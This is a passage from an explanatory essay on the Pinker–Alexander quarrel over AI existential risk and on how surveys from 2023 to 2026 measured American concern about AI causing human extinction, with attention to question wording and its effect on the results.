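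Both men also made the quarrel personal. In 2023, Pinker wrote that the people worried about AI pile up "one dubious assumption after another", and Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) printed his remarks with approval. His concern is fair for any argument whose probabilities multiply, but he also complained about whom these people associate with, which is irrelevant to the argument. Alexander called Pinker's writing on the subject "dishonorable", and joked that he had proposed a debate only because duelling was illegal.

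Pinker and Alexander disagree less about what to do than the insults suggest. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Alexander, who put the chance of extinction at 20 per cent in June, wants better safety research too. He also wants an international agreement to slow AI down, which is harder to justify if the danger is as exaggerated as Pinker thinks.

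### How many Americans shared the ridicule?

Well before Trump's posts, a large share of Americans told pollsters that they took the danger seriously. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 1,099 American adults, collected between May and July 2023 as part of the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Of these adults, 47.9 per cent agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction".

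People could choose from three degrees of agreement, the mildest of which was "somewhat agree", and three of disagreement, so the result doesn't mean that nearly half the country expected to die. The percentage also appears to leave out those who chose "no opinion". If 15 per cent of the sample had chosen that, for example, only about 41 per cent of everyone questioned would have agreed.

Another weakness of agree-or-disagree questions is that some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. In the same survey, 57.2 per cent agreed that "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems". The two shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so some people probably agreed with both statements. Both could be true, because people who fully control an AI could still use it to kill everyone, but it seems unlikely that many respondents had this in mind.

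Anthis and colleagues found that wording made little difference to support for a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 69.1 per cent when the question gave the case for a pause, and 65.9 per cent when they framed it from the critics' point of view. But people may have firmer views about a pause than about extinction, so wording could have had more effect on their answers about extinction.

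They also copied a YouGov question that began "How concerned, if at all, are you" and asked about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". This question measures concern, which people can feel about things they think unlikely. A mother may worry whenever her son flies, even if she knows that planes hardly ever crash. The table shows how the answers vary with the question.

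| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | Agreement that AI is "likely" to cause human extinction | 47.9% agreed |
| AIMS, 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 51.5% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, 2023 | The same question about concern | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, September 2026 | Size of the risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
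| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern about a potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned |

The last figure, from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is the highest, but it is not good evidence that concern has risen by more than 20 points since 2023, because Quinnipiac asked about a "threat", which is milder than the certain end of the human race. Quinnipiac also reported in its press release that Americans are much more worried about people using AI to harm others, as CBS News found too. The best evidence of a real increase is YouGov's comparison over time, which shows one among liberals but not conservatives.

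Politico's poll gives the best idea of how many people might have laughed along with Trump. About 63 per cent of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The other 37 per cent included people who saw a smaller risk and people who didn't know, so those who found the warning ridiculous were a minority, possibly a small one. But Politico didn't ask how AI would destroy humanity, and some of the worried majority may also have been thinking of marching robots.
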